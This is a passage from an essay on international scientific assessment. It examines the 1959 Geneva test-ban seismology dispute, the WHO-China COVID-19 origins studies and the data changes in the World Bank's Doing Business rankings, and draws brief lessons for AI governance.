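Formal negotiations on a treaty began on 31 October 1958. The United States carried out several more underground tests that month, and on 5 January 1959 it told the other side what its seismologists had learned. The first movement was harder to see than they had thought, and about twice as many earthquakes as they had thought were as strong as an explosion of a given size. According to the new figures, the agreed network would work reliably only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, unless governments added posts and inspections. Carl Romney, an air force seismologist, told Congress that probably 700 to 3,000 events a year could be mistaken for a 5-kiloton explosion, not 20 to 100.

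Albert Latter and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, then found that a country might be able to cheat by testing a bomb in a large underground cavity. An explosion in a small chamber crushes the surrounding rock and sends out a strong seismic wave. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is low enough for the rock to spring back, and the wave is much weaker. Latter calculated that a cavity could reduce the signal by a factor of up to 300, which would make a 300-kiloton explosion look like one of 1 kiloton. A panel of American experts thought a tenfold reduction more likely. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that the Soviet side was outraged and asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to get around it.

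The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the posts. The Soviet draft would have staffed them with citizens of the host country and one controller from the other side. The United States and Britain wanted international staff. In February 1959, the press report *Deadlock at Geneva* described Soviet delegates asking how they could know that international staff would not cover up for the West. The Western delegates replied that such staff offered the only true guarantee.

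Both sides had reason to worry. Western scientists had pointed out that local staff could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires in a seismograph. The Soviet Union expected most international staff to sympathise with the West. Khrushchev made the same complaint about the UN Secretariat the following year, and in 1961 his negotiators demanded a three-man "troika" at the head of the test-ban organisation too.

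### Two readings of the same seismograms

The Soviet Union refused for ten months to discuss the new data, then agreed to a second meeting of scientists. They met as Technical Working Group 2 in late November and December 1959, again under Fisk and Fedorov. The American scientists had instructions to update the detection estimates. Jacobson and Stein infer from the Soviet scientists' behaviour that they could not accept anything that made the 1958 network look less effective.

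They first argued about the instruments. The Americans had used a standard seismograph, the Benioff, which did not exactly match the specifications in the 1958 report. Fedorov's team argued that the new data were therefore irrelevant. Fisk replied that no existing instrument, including the Soviet ones, met those specifications.

They then disagreed about which readings to count. Seismic waves are weak at distances of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres because of the structure of the Earth's interior. The Soviet scientists left out readings from this "shadow zone", along with low readings from two Californian stations, and they excluded data for the smaller explosions. The Americans used everything. The two sides ended up with different formulas for how the magnitude of the seismic signal (M) depends on the explosion's yield in kilotons (Y):

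- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The formulas differ by only about 0.1 for a 20-kiloton explosion, but by 0.55 for a 1-kiloton explosion. The 0.55 difference has a large effect because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones.

| | 1958 report | American view, 1959 | Soviet view, 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of a 1-kiloton explosion | Not given here | 3.65 | 4.2 |
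| Earthquakes a year above that magnitude | 10,000 | 25,000 | 3,000 |

The tone also got worse. John Tukey, an American mathematician, said that other statisticians would look in "a very peculiar way" at anyone who used the Soviet method. Fedorov asked why Latter, who had publicly opposed a ban, had come at all. The group agreed on some technical improvements and listed them in an annex to its report. Three more annexes gave the separate views of the American, British and Soviet delegations.

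### How much of the failure was due to new evidence?

The new evidence was real and would have been a problem for any group of scientists. The 1958 estimates for underground explosions relied heavily on one small test. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, Fisk told American officials in private that the new data were considerably more reliable. The State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group* shows that British and American scientists together concluded that it might not be possible to offer a system as reliable as the 1958 experts had estimated. Britain wanted a ban, so its scientists had little reason to exaggerate the difficulties.

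Hans Bethe's change of mind is even better evidence. In 1958 Bethe, a physicist and prominent supporter of a ban, presented a paper that claimed to prove that muffling an underground explosion was impossible, but in 1959 he helped Latter present the theory that it could be done.

But new evidence can't explain why the scientists split along national lines. Barth found no exceptions, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about a test ban. On an open scientific question, at least a few people would normally side with the other delegation. Barth found no proof that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that the Americans had orders to disagree. The data were uncertain enough for both sides to defend their governments' positions sincerely.

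Some arguments were harder to defend as science. Harold Brown, one of the American delegates, reported in *Telegram From Harold Brown to McCone* that the Soviet side insisted drilling would always find radioactive debris. But the area to be searched was closer to 2,000 square kilometres than the 200 mentioned in 1958, and Bethe had calculated that finding the debris by drilling could take 50,000 years. Brown was not neutral, but the meeting records also show that the Soviet side refused to revise the 1958 estimates.

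Later measurements matched neither delegation's position. A formula that seismologists derived from Nevada tests and published in 1981 gives a magnitude of 3.92 for a 1-kiloton explosion, almost exactly halfway between the two positions. At the main Soviet test site, the figure was about 4.45, so explosions there were easier to detect than either side had claimed. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 events a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. According to Richards and Zavales, it was clear by the early 1970s that the true number was about zero.

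The Soviet scientists were closer to the truth about whether monitoring could work, but they reached their view partly by leaving out inconvenient data. The Americans treated the data more carefully but were much too pessimistic, partly because they relied almost entirely on the first and fastest seismic wave. An observer in 1959 who judged the two sides by their methods would have backed the Americans and been wrong about whether monitoring could work.

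Governments had made the scientists' job harder by not deciding how much risk they would accept. Without an agreed limit, any statement that detection was difficult also counted as an argument against a treaty. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain avoided the problem by banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

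### The Group of Scientific Experts

These tests gave seismologists far more data. After the Geneva talks, the American government also increased its spending on seismology more than thirtyfold and set up about 125 standard stations, most of them outside the United States. By the late 1960s, detection had reached the level the American government had wanted in 1963.

In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts, which Sweden had proposed. Its members were government experts, as in 1958 and 1959, but this time they designed a system for exchanging seismic data. Their mandate did not allow them to judge whether the system would be adequate for a test ban. A Soviet or American seismologist could therefore agree to a data format or a method for locating earthquakes without conceding anything about a treaty.

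The group also tested its ideas in practice. In its first large trial, in 1984, countries exchanged basic measurements, such as the time and strength of each signal. In 1991 they sent the recordings themselves, and experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington processed them. A third trial began in 1995 with a single prototype centre near Washington. When diplomats were ready to negotiate a complete ban in the mid-1990s, they already had a basic working system that experts from many countries had helped to build.

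This took about twenty years, which would be far too slow for AI, but that was partly because the nuclear powers weren't seriously negotiating a complete ban for most of that time. The group shows that national delegates can produce good shared science when they are asked to build something they can test together and are not asked for a verdict.

### Shared analysis and national verdicts

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It is not yet in force because several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States, China and North Korea, have not done so. A preparatory organisation in Vienna nevertheless runs most of the monitoring system.

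The seismic network has places for 170 stations, about as many as the land posts in the 1958 plan. Fifty primary stations send data continuously to the International Data Centre in Vienna, and 120 auxiliary stations send data on request. Other stations detect sound waves in the air and the oceans or collect radioactive particles and gases. Host countries generally operate the stations on their territory, as the Soviet Union had wanted. But the stations add a digital signature to their data, which makes the old trick with the wires much harder to hide. A country that tampered with one station would also have to explain why its data didn't match the data from the others.

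At the data centre, computers combine the signals into a list of events, which international staff then check and correct. They also screen out events that look natural, such as those deeper than anyone could have drilled. The Soviet delegation suggested a similar depth rule in 1959. Member states receive both the raw data and the analysis, so a government that distrusts the staff can redo the analysis itself.

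Governments, not the centre's staff, decide whether a country has carried out a nuclear test. The treaty's protocol says the centre's products are "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", which "shall remain the responsibility of States Parties". Once the treaty is in force, a state could ask for an inspection on the basis of the shared data or its own intelligence, as long as that did not come from ordinary spying. At least 30 of the 51 governments on the executive council would have to approve the inspection.

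Because the centre's staff don't announce that a government has cheated, governments have less reason to put pressure on them. But if a powerful country broke the ban, its allies could look at the same data as everyone else and say they were not convinced. The quality of the centre's analysis matters most to governments with no seismologists of their own, because they depend on it and are the least able to check it.

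### The North Korean test of February 2013

On 12 February 2013, 94 seismic stations around the world recorded waves from north-eastern North Korea, which had not signed the treaty and had no monitoring stations of its own. The first automatic results reached member states in just over an hour, before North Korea announced that it had carried out a nuclear test.

The centre put the magnitude at 4.9 and the location close to North Korea's two earlier tests. The signals looked like those of an explosion, but seismic waves can't show whether an explosion was nuclear, and the magnitude alone doesn't give the yield. A magnitude of 4.9 means about 16 kilotons under the later formula for Nevada and about 4 under the formula for the main Soviet test site. Neither formula is based on North Korean rock, so an analyst has to judge which is more suitable or find a better one.

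Governments' estimates of the yield differed. South Korea's defence ministry estimated 6 to 7 kilotons, while a German government institute initially suggested about 40. The United States said that the explosion was probably nuclear and had a yield of several kilotons. A disagreement of this size had helped to wreck the talks in 1959, but it hardly mattered in 2013, because no government needed an exact yield to conclude that North Korea had tested a weapon. The UN Security Council unanimously imposed new sanctions on 7 March.

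The physical proof came in early April, 55 days after the explosion, when a station at Takasaki in Japan detected two radioactive forms of xenon, a gas that can leak out of the ground after a nuclear test. Their proportions fitted a nuclear explosion on 12 February. Governments had been free to act before then on the seismic data, their own intelligence and North Korea's announcement. If they had needed a verdict from the international staff first, they might have waited until April, or indefinitely if no gas had escaped.

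This case was easy in one respect, because North Korea announced the test. Very small explosions are harder to confirm. Since 2019, the United States has accused Russia of conducting tests too small for the network to detect reliably, which Russia denies. The shared data can't settle that dispute, so other governments have to decide how far they trust American intelligence.

### Measurements that no state controls

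The division of labour works because a country cannot stop seismic waves at its border. North Korea refused to take part, but the data centre still had plenty to analyse. A country that suspects the centre of bias can check its results against those of hundreds of other seismic stations run by universities and national agencies. The methods were also in place before the event, so nobody could choose a formula to suit one country.

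Evidence about AI is often much easier to withhold than evidence of a nuclear test, because developers decide who can test the models they keep on their own servers. An international centre could analyse the test results it received, but it could not independently tell whether any were missing. Shared testing methods, which the United States and China have discussed, would not solve that problem.

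Models that anyone can download are closer to the seismic case than closed models are. Institutes in several countries could run the same tests on identical copies, send the full records to a common centre and leave governments to judge the danger for themselves. Governments would first have to negotiate access to closed models, whereas they can record seismic waves without anyone's permission.

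## The origins of COVID-19: a joint team with the country under study

Unlike a nuclear test, the first weeks of the COVID-19 outbreak left few traces that scientists abroad could study without China's help. The patient files, market records and laboratory notebooks from Wuhan were in China, whose government had a strong interest in what they showed. In early 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) sent foreign scientists to examine the evidence jointly with Chinese colleagues. A separate group of experts reviewed the question for WHO until 2025. Both groups thought the virus had most likely come from an animal, but neither saw all the records it wanted.

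### The terms of reference

In May 2020, WHO's member states asked its Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, to help identify the "zoonotic source" of the virus, meaning the animal it came from, and how it reached humans. This wording presupposed an animal source. It didn't rule out a laboratory accident with a virus taken from bats, but it gave no reason to focus the work on laboratories.

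WHO sent a small team to China that July to settle the details. In the terms of reference, WHO (2020) promised to exclude no hypothesis. But the explanations it listed for the outbreak in Wuhan were a person infected elsewhere, an infected animal and, less likely, contaminated products. It mentioned laboratory workers only as one of several groups whose stored blood the team might test. The studies would build on work already done in China "rather than duplicate" it, and China and WHO would have to agree on the team's final membership.

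Reuters' *US denounces terms for WHO-led inquiry into coronavirus origins* (2020) reports that an American health official complained in November 2020 that WHO had not negotiated the terms transparently and that they did not match the member states' request. The Trump administration was not a neutral critic, since it had been accusing WHO of favouring China. But China Daily (2020) had reported in August that Tedros himself said WHO and Chinese experts drafted the terms, so the country under study had helped to write the questions.

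### Seventeen Chinese and seventeen international members

WHO advertised for experts in August 2020 and also considered candidates proposed by governments. It chose ten and sent the list to Beijing on 30 September. China replied two weeks later that it had no objection. China could object to foreigners who were coming to study an outbreak on its territory, although in 1945 most UN members had refused to give governments a veto over the hiring of their own nationals.

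The final report by WHO (2021) lists 17 Chinese and 17 international members. The international members were the ten selected scientists plus seven experts and support staff from WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health. Peter Ben Embarek, a Danish food safety specialist at WHO, co-led the team with Liang Wannian of China.

Formally, every member served in a personal scientific capacity and had an equal say. At the opening meeting, the visiting members met scientists who were leading or contributing to China's official response to the pandemic. Even in a personal capacity, these scientists would have found it hard to sign a finding that embarrassed the authorities they worked with. The team worked by consensus, but if it had voted, neither half could have outvoted the other because they were equal in number.

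### Who held the data

The joint study lasted 28 days, from 14 January to 10 February 2021. The visitors spent the first two weeks in quarantine and worked by video. They were under health monitoring for the other two weeks, so the team had to plan and agree on every visit and interview in advance.

Chinese researchers had carried out the main studies and presented the results. In one, 233 health institutions in Wuhan reviewed 76,253 records of respiratory illness from October and November 2019. They found 92 patients whose illness could have been COVID-19, then ruled out all 92 after further tests and clinical review. The international members questioned the method and asked for more analysis. But someone who sees only a summary of the search can't tell whether staff missed a possible case among the other 76,000 records.

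At WHO's *Press briefing by the international team* (2021), held on 30 March when the report came out, Ben Embarek said the team had difficulty getting raw data for "many good reasons". He said privacy laws restricted what China could share with foreigners, as they would in most countries, and assembling files from hundreds of clinics would have taken a long time. These reasons are plausible, at least for patient records, but less convincing for information about animals or laboratory work, which involves much less private medical data. Where the team had not seen everything it wanted, it recommended access in a second phase.

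The cooperation gave outsiders evidence they would not otherwise have had. Peter Daszak, who co-led the work on animals, said China had never before published the results of tests on tens of thousands of animal samples or on more than 900 swabs from the Huanan seafood market, where many of the first known patients had worked or shopped. Ben Embarek thought the team would have produced "a very small report" without close collaboration. He was defending his own work, but he was probably right that a team with no Chinese partners would have learned less in those four weeks.

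### The scale and the ratings

The team considered four ways the virus could have entered the human population. It rated each on a five-step scale: extremely unlikely, unlikely, possible, likely and very likely. The members called the scale "arbitrary" and did not attach probabilities to the steps.

| Pathway | Rating | Did the team propose follow-up studies? |
|---|---|---|
| From an animal to people through another animal | Likely to very likely | Yes |
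| Directly from an animal to people | Possible to likely | Yes |
| Through frozen food or its packaging | Possible | Yes |
| Through a laboratory incident | Extremely unlikely | No |

For the laboratory incident, the team suggested only regular internal reviews of high-security laboratories worldwide and attention to any new evidence.

The arguments for a laboratory incident were that accidents happen, that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced the closest known relative of the virus that causes COVID-19, and that Wuhan's disease control centre had moved its laboratory to a site near the market on 2 December 2019. The arguments against it were that this relative was still distant, with a genome only 96.2% the same, and that there was no record of a closer one in any laboratory before the outbreak. The Wuhan laboratories were also well run and had seen no suspicious illness among their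 staff, and blood tests on workers had found no antibodies to the virus.

Scientists elsewhere could check the genetic comparison but not most of the rest, because it came from the laboratories themselves. Ben Embarek said the team had not done "a full investigation or audit" and had relied on hours of discussion with staff and managers. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, said a true forensic examination was "not what we are there to do".

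A laboratory's denial that it had an accident can be weak evidence, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a laboratory had an accident. A laboratory that had no accident will always report none, but one that had an accident will also report none in 80% of cases, because it doesn't know or won't admit it. After a denial, the observer's estimate should fall only to about 8%. If outside auditors then search the records and find nothing, and such an audit would miss one accident in ten, the estimate should fall to about 1%. The 10% is not an estimate of what happened in Wuhan. A finding of "no evidence of an accident" is much stronger evidence when it comes from a search that would have found one than when it comes from a conversation with the laboratory.

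The team was also more generous to the frozen food hypothesis, which it rated two steps higher. It described the probability of contamination from an animal reservoir as very low, and wrote that infection from imported frozen goods would have been "extraordinary" in 2019, when the virus was not yet widespread. These statements seem to support a rating of "unlikely" better than "possible". The market's supply chains reached 20 countries, so under this hypothesis the virus could have come from outside China. The ratings alone can't show whether that possibility influenced anyone, but they suggest that the team used different standards for the two hypotheses.

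### What Ben Embarek said about pressure

At the March briefing, a reporter asked about Chinese pressure on the investigation and the report. Ben Embarek acknowledged political pressure "from all sides", including from outside China, but said that nobody had pressed the team to remove a critical element. He said the members had argued over the wording until they reached a consensus, and would have printed their different views if they had not reached one.

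Ben Embarek gave a more detailed account to the Danish broadcaster TV2 for a documentary shown in August 2021. China Digital Times' *WHO Probe Leader Says Chinese Pressure Blocked Research Into Lab Accident Theory* reproduces the Washington Post's report of the interview. He said the Chinese researchers at first did not want the report to mention a laboratory, because they considered the idea impossible and a waste of time. The international side insisted that it be included. The two sides were still arguing 48 hours before the mission ended, when his Chinese counterpart agreed to include the hypothesis on condition that the team did not recommend specific studies of it.

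The published report fits this account, since the laboratory incident is the only pathway for which it proposes no follow-up studies. Ben Embarek's two statements are also compatible if read strictly, because nobody needed to remove a recommendation that the Chinese side had never allowed into the text.

Critics drew stronger conclusions. The Washington Examiner's *WHO leader says Chinese pressure shaped conclusions on lab leak* said Ben Embarek had admitted that Chinese officials pressured the team to conclude that a leak was "extremely unlikely". His words quoted above describe a bargain over including the hypothesis and recommending research, not an order about the rating. Before the report came out, The New Daily (2021) reported that repeated delays had raised questions about whether the Chinese side was trying to skew the conclusions. That inference from the timing may have been correct,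 but Ben Embarek's testimony is better evidence because he was in the room.

He also told TV2 that a laboratory employee who caught the virus while collecting samples in the field would fall under one of the likely hypotheses, according to Philstar's *Documentary probing COVID-19 source puts China lab back under spotlight* (2021). The South China Morning Post reported that WHO denied this was a change of position. A worker infected by a bat in a cave could count as direct infection from an animal, which the team rated "possible to likely", or as infection through laboratory activities, which it rated "extremely unlikely". Readers can't interpret either rating without knowing which category the team used for such cases.

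### The Director-General, fourteen governments and China

On the day the report appeared, Tedros said of its laboratory rating, "I do not believe that this assessment was extensive enough," according to The Express Tribune's *WHO says Covid-19 origins study not extensive enough, cites data access 'difficulties'*. He said team members had told him they had difficulty accessing raw data, and that the laboratory hypothesis needed further investigation, possibly by specialists he was ready to send. He also wanted scientists to have access to biological samples from at least September 2019, according to Washington Examiner's *WHO chief says investigation with China into Wuhan lab not extensive enough*.

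The head of an international secretariat was publicly disagreeing with a major conclusion of a study his organisation had convened. He had no power to change the text the joint team had agreed, but he could tell readers how far to trust it. American officials had called him too close to China, so he may have had political reasons to speak out. But his main complaint about data was consistent with what Ben Embarek said at the briefing.

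The same day, 14 governments, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan, Australia and South Korea, issued a joint statement, which the British government published as *WHO-convened COVID-19 origins study*. They said that the study had been "significantly delayed and lacked access to complete, original data and samples", but did not accuse China by name of hiding anything. They noted the recommendation for further animal studies and urged WHO to begin the second phase. They did not mention a laboratory leak, so people who cite the statement as support for that hypothesis are reading too much into it.

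China's experts answered by pointing to the joint authorship. At a press conference in Beijing on 31 March, Liang presented the ratings as an assessment by experts from both WHO and China, according to Xinhua's *Global study on COVID-19 origins finds lab origin "extremely unlikely"* (2021). This was a good argument, because foreign scientists had agreed to every rating. Approval at the climate panel makes it harder for a reluctant government to dismiss a finding, but here approval by outsiders helped the government under study to defend one.

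In July 2021, Tedros was still asking China for raw data on the first days of the outbreak, as Interaksyon's *China should provide raw data on pandemic’s origins* (2021) reported. Later that month, China rejected WHO's plan for a second phase, which included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. In September, China released its own chronicle of the joint study. Excerpts in China Daily's *China releases chronicle of international cooperation on WHO-convened Global Study* (2021) include a call for "sticking to the spirit of science".

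### A standing group without a Chinese half

Tedros had meanwhile launched the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). WHO appointed its members to serve in a personal capacity, and no country was guaranteed half the seats. Some members, including the Dutch virologist Marion Koopmans, had been on the joint team, so the change was more in the rules than in the expertise. In the terms of reference, WHO (2021) asked the group to independently evaluate all available findings on the origins of the virus and to advise on the next studies.

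SAGO met behind closed doors from November 2021 to June 2025, whereas the joint team spent four weeks in Wuhan. It published initial findings in 2022 and WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) on 27 June 2025. *COVID's origins*, a summary in *Nature* by 23 of the group's 27 original members, reported that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supported an animal origin, but that when, where and how the virus reached people could not be known for certain until WHO received the information it had requested or more data became available.

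SAGO was much less dismissive of a laboratory accident than the joint team had been. Its chair, Marietjie Venter, said that the hypothesis could not be "investigated or excluded", according to Health Policy Watch's *Animal source most likely origin of SARS-CoV2 but findings inconclusive*. This meant that the group lacked the evidence to rate an accident at the bottom of a scale of likelihood, not that an accident was more likely than an animal origin.

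Tedros listed what China had not provided despite repeated requests, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*:

- hundreds of genetic sequences of the virus from people who fell ill early in the pandemic
- more detailed information on the animals sold at markets in Wuhan
- information on the work done in Wuhan's laboratories and on their biosafety conditions

Governments other than China also withheld material. SAGO and WHO had asked several states, including China, Germany and the United States, for information about an unpublished intelligence report mentioned in the press, and had received none by the time SAGO finished writing. The United States had signed the 2021 statement demanding full access to data. Venter said the intelligence material SAGO did assess was speculative and lacked scientific support. Without the underlying evidence, SAGO could not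 tell whether the unpublished material was any better.

Global News reported that one SAGO member resigned and three others asked WHO to remove their names from the report. Tedros said some disagreement was to be expected. The group published without them, so no member could block the text. But readers can't learn from a missing name which finding a member disputed, or why. The Irish member's notes in the interim AI safety report were more informative because they gave his objections alongside his name.

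One critic told Inter Press Service (2025) that the report "adds almost nothing" to what a few independent investigators had already found. The complaint is fair as far as new evidence goes. It is less fair on the laboratory hypothesis, because WHO's experts had replaced a confident rating with an admission that they could not judge it.

### When an interested party holds the records

The two studies support only a limited conclusion about authorship. Once China no longer supplied half the authors, WHO's experts described the gaps more openly, but they still did not get the missing data. The change in openness may also have had other causes. By 2025, WHO could report several years of unanswered requests for data, whereas in 2021 the joint team could still hope that a second phase would fill the gaps. The joint team also had reason to be tactful, because it needed China's cooperation to continue.

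Joint authorship probably gave the team some access but made its report somewhat less candid. If WHO had sent an independent team in January 2021, free to write what it liked, China might have kept it out. But an independent group can at least refuse to present missing evidence as a reassuring finding. It can publish each request with its date and the reply, identify which facts come only from the party under study, and state whether it searched and found nothing or was unable to search. The joint team gave much of this information at its press briefing, but a minister who read only the summary would have seen the words "extremely unlikely".

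The same problem arises whenever one state or company holds the decisive records, as it does for scientists who rely on AI developers' accounts of their own systems. If authors treat the holder's denial as strong evidence, the holder gains by keeping the records closed. Leaving the question open gives the holder a reason to release them, because suspicion remains until it does, although that suspicion also falls on an innocent holder with good legal reasons for refusing. Suspicion evidently wasn't enough to make China release its records, or else some of them no longer existed, and outsiders can't tell which.

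## The World Bank's business rankings: international staff under pressure

The foreign scientists in Wuhan depended on China for their evidence and had to agree their text with Chinese colleagues. No government had similar control over the World Bank's Doing Business report, a yearly ranking of countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Bank staff designed the questions, calculated the scores and wrote the text without needing any government's approval. The Bank's founding treaty also obliges staff to serve the Bank alone, much as the UN Charter does for UN staff. Even so, managers at the Bank had the data for four countries changed in two editions.

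Doing Business relied on the Bank's own survey rather than a review of existing research, so it was not a scientific assessment in the strict sense. But the case is unusually well documented. In January 2021 the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers collected about five million documents, reviewed 80,000 of them and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reports their findings. The lawyers could not recover messages from the phones of people who had left, because the Bank's policy was to wipe those phones.

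### How the index worked

The staff invented a standard small company and asked lawyers, accountants and other specialists in 190 economies what it would have to do to register, get a building permit, pay its taxes and so on. The answers covered each country's largest business city, plus a second city in countries with more than 100 million people, such as China.

The staff converted each answer into a score from 0 to 100:

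score = 100 × (worst value − country's value) ÷ (worst value − best value)

They averaged the scores within each of ten topics, averaged the ten topics, and ranked the economies by the result.

Small edits could therefore change a country's rank. The best value for the time needed to start a company was half a day and the worst was 100 days, so taking five days off a country's figure raised that score by about 5 points. Time made up a quarter of the topic score, and the topic made up a tenth of the overall score, so the overall score rose by about 0.13 points. In the 2018 edition, China rose seven places with a gain of just under one point, so a gain of 0.13 points could move a country about one place in that part of the table. Legal questions had a larger effect, because one extra point on the index of lenders' and borrowers' legal rights added half a point to the overall score, and lawyers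 could disagree about whether a law qualified for that point.

### China in the 2018 edition

China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition. From May 2017, senior Chinese officials repeatedly told the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, that the ranking did not reflect their reforms. Kim replied that the method might need an update, but he also encouraged them to make reforms that would count under the existing one. He said he gave the same answer to every government that complained.

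At the time, the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital. China, an important shareholder, was uneasy about how the Bank would recalculate ownership shares. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, told the investigators that the Bank would have been in "very deep trouble" if the capital campaign had missed its goals.

On 16 October 2017, a Doing Business manager approved the final report for printing, with China in 85th place. China's score had improved, but countries close to it in the ranking had improved more. The next day, Kim's chief of staff and another aide met the managers to discuss how to raise China's rank. Within three days, the Bank's managers had considered several options.

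| Option | China's rank | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the data as calculated | 85 | The president's aides held up the report |
| Add Hong Kong's data to China's | 70 | Georgieva ruled it out for political reasons |
| Use only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores | Higher than 85 | Managers dropped it because similar countries would rise too |
| Change three of China's data points | 78 | The Bank published it |

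According to Machen and colleagues, Georgieva took charge of the problem on 18 October. After the first two ideas for raising China's rank failed, the head of the research department suggested going back to the real numbers and adding a long explanation of the country's progress. Instead, managers worked with Simeon Djankov, Georgieva's adviser and a founder of Doing Business, to find specific answers they could change.

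They looked for answers that someone could reasonably question and that they could change without affecting other countries' scores. They changed three. One concerned a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and the team had at first declined to give China full credit for it, but now gave it more. The other two were in the topics on starting a business and paying taxes. Together, the three changes put China back at exactly 78.

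Georgieva later thanked the head of research for doing his "bit for multilateralism", which he took to mean not angering China during the capital negotiations. She went to a manager's home on the weekend before publication to pick up a printed copy.

Some experts supported the new answer on secured loans, so a reviewer who saw only that answer would have had little reason to object. Managers were at fault because they chose it knowing which way they wanted the score to go, and did not look for equally doubtful answers that already favoured China.

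The Conversable Economist blog post *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021) attributes the changes to pressure from national governments on people inside the Bank. Machen and colleagues wrote more cautiously that their review did not imply improper conduct by Chinese or other officials, who often had a legitimate interest in their countries' ranks. One Chinese official told Georgieva over dinner that she was responsible for making sure the report recognised China's reforms. That is strong lobbying, but Machen and colleagues do not describe any official asking for a particular number or threatening to withhold money.

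### Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition

Each edition also listed the countries that had improved most. In August 2019, the draft list for the 2020 edition ranked Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, by then a director in the research department, told the team to find a way to move Jordan out of first place. According to one manager, he said a country under so much economic and social strain would not be a credible winner.

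He first sent an employee to Jordan to check whether its reforms were real. When the employee reported that the data were correct, the team looked for ways to raise Saudi Arabia instead. They added a point for its treatment of debts, which raised its legal rights score from 3 to 4, and reduced the estimated time companies needed to comply with a new value added tax. Saudi Arabia moved to the top of the list. Its overall rank hardly changed. The Bank published it as 62nd, and the corrected data put it 63rd. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so the team changed its data too, which did not affect its rank.

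Machen and colleagues think the change was probably meant to reward Saudi Arabia, which was paying the Bank for a large amount of advice, some of it on matters that Doing Business measured. In January 2019, Djankov had predicted in a speech there that the Bank's advice would bring big gains in the ranking. He told the investigators that two senior officials in the Bank's Middle East department had pushed for the change. Both denied suggesting that Jordan should lose first place. The investigators found no sign that the president's office or the Bank's board was involved.

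Azerbaijan's data changed in the other direction. Djankov suspected that its government had influenced the private specialists who answered the questionnaires. The team checked and confirmed most of the reforms, but he had three of them left out anyway. He also brought forward a change of method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The country fell off the list of top improvers and appeared in 34th place instead of 28th.

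Djankov still maintained that he had been right about Azerbaijan. His suspicion was reasonable in itself, since a government that wants a better rank has good reason to coach the people who fill in the forms. But he overruled the only people who had looked into it. This can happen without any government interfering, so rules that protect staff from governments would not have prevented it.

### Why the staff complied

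According to Machen and colleagues, the people who changed the numbers knew it was wrong. In 2017, managers told them the instructions came from the top of the Bank, and they thought they could lose their jobs if they refused. In the later case, Djankov had said at a team meeting that he had connections in the Bank's ethics office and would find out if anyone complained about him. Nobody reported concerns about the data to the research department's management until he had left.

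Staff on short-term contracts were the most exposed, because the Bank could decline to renew them, and some would then have lost the right to stay in the United States. Permanent employees were afraid too. Several said they had missed promotions or lost responsibilities after resisting Djankov.

The team also had few written rules. Staff said it was against Bank policy to announce a new method and apply it in the same edition, but nobody could produce a written version of that policy. Djankov defended leaving out Azerbaijan's reforms by citing the "Uzbekistan Protocol", an unwritten practice of holding back suspicious reforms. Some of his colleagues had never heard of it. Without a written procedure to cite, an employee who disagreed with a manager could appeal only to their own judgement.

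The Bank made this worse by also selling governments advice on how to improve their business rules, since a better rank was a convenient way to show that the advice had worked. Members of the team said that colleagues in the advisory departments lobbied them on behalf of client countries. An organisation that needs governments' money can put pressure on its researchers even when no government does. The UN panel on AI is somewhat exposed to this, because the office that coordinates its secretariat also raises its funds.

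### Denials and the end of the index

Georgieva, who by then led the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role, according to a statement quoted in Devex's *The World Bank's Doing Business scandal*. The IMF's executive board reviewed the matter in October 2021, decided that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly, and kept her in her job.

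Kim acknowledged asking his staff where China would rank, but said they might have mistaken his curiosity for an instruction. He said he remembered the talk of adding data from Hong Kong or other territories as informal and probably a joke. The investigators found no proof that he had ordered improper changes, though his aides evidently believed they were doing what he wanted.

Djankov said he had no part in revising the 2018 edition and had been in London for most of the period. Entry records show he was in the Bank's Washington offices shortly before publication. In an email, he had praised the changes to China's data as "excellent work" and told the team to publish. He said he did not remember writing it. The evidence against him is therefore stronger than the evidence against Kim, whose involvement is largely inferred from what Kim's aides did.

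The changes to China's data stayed hidden for more than two years. In January 2018, less than three months after the edition containing them appeared, the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, publicly questioned how the index had treated Chile. He soon withdrew part of his criticism, saying he had seen no sign that anyone had manipulated the published numbers, and resigned. According to the Center for Global Development's *Data manipulation scandal could topple heads World Bank and IMF explained*, oddly timed changes of method had driven Chile's results, though there was no proof of a political motive. If even the chief economist did not know about the changes to China's data, outside readers had little chance of noticing them.

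Members of the Doing Business team reported the problem in 2020. The Bank acknowledged irregularities that August, and in December it published corrected data and the findings of an internal audit (World Bank, 2020). On 16 September 2021 its board released the WilmerHale report, and the Bank ended the index the same day (World Bank, 2021).

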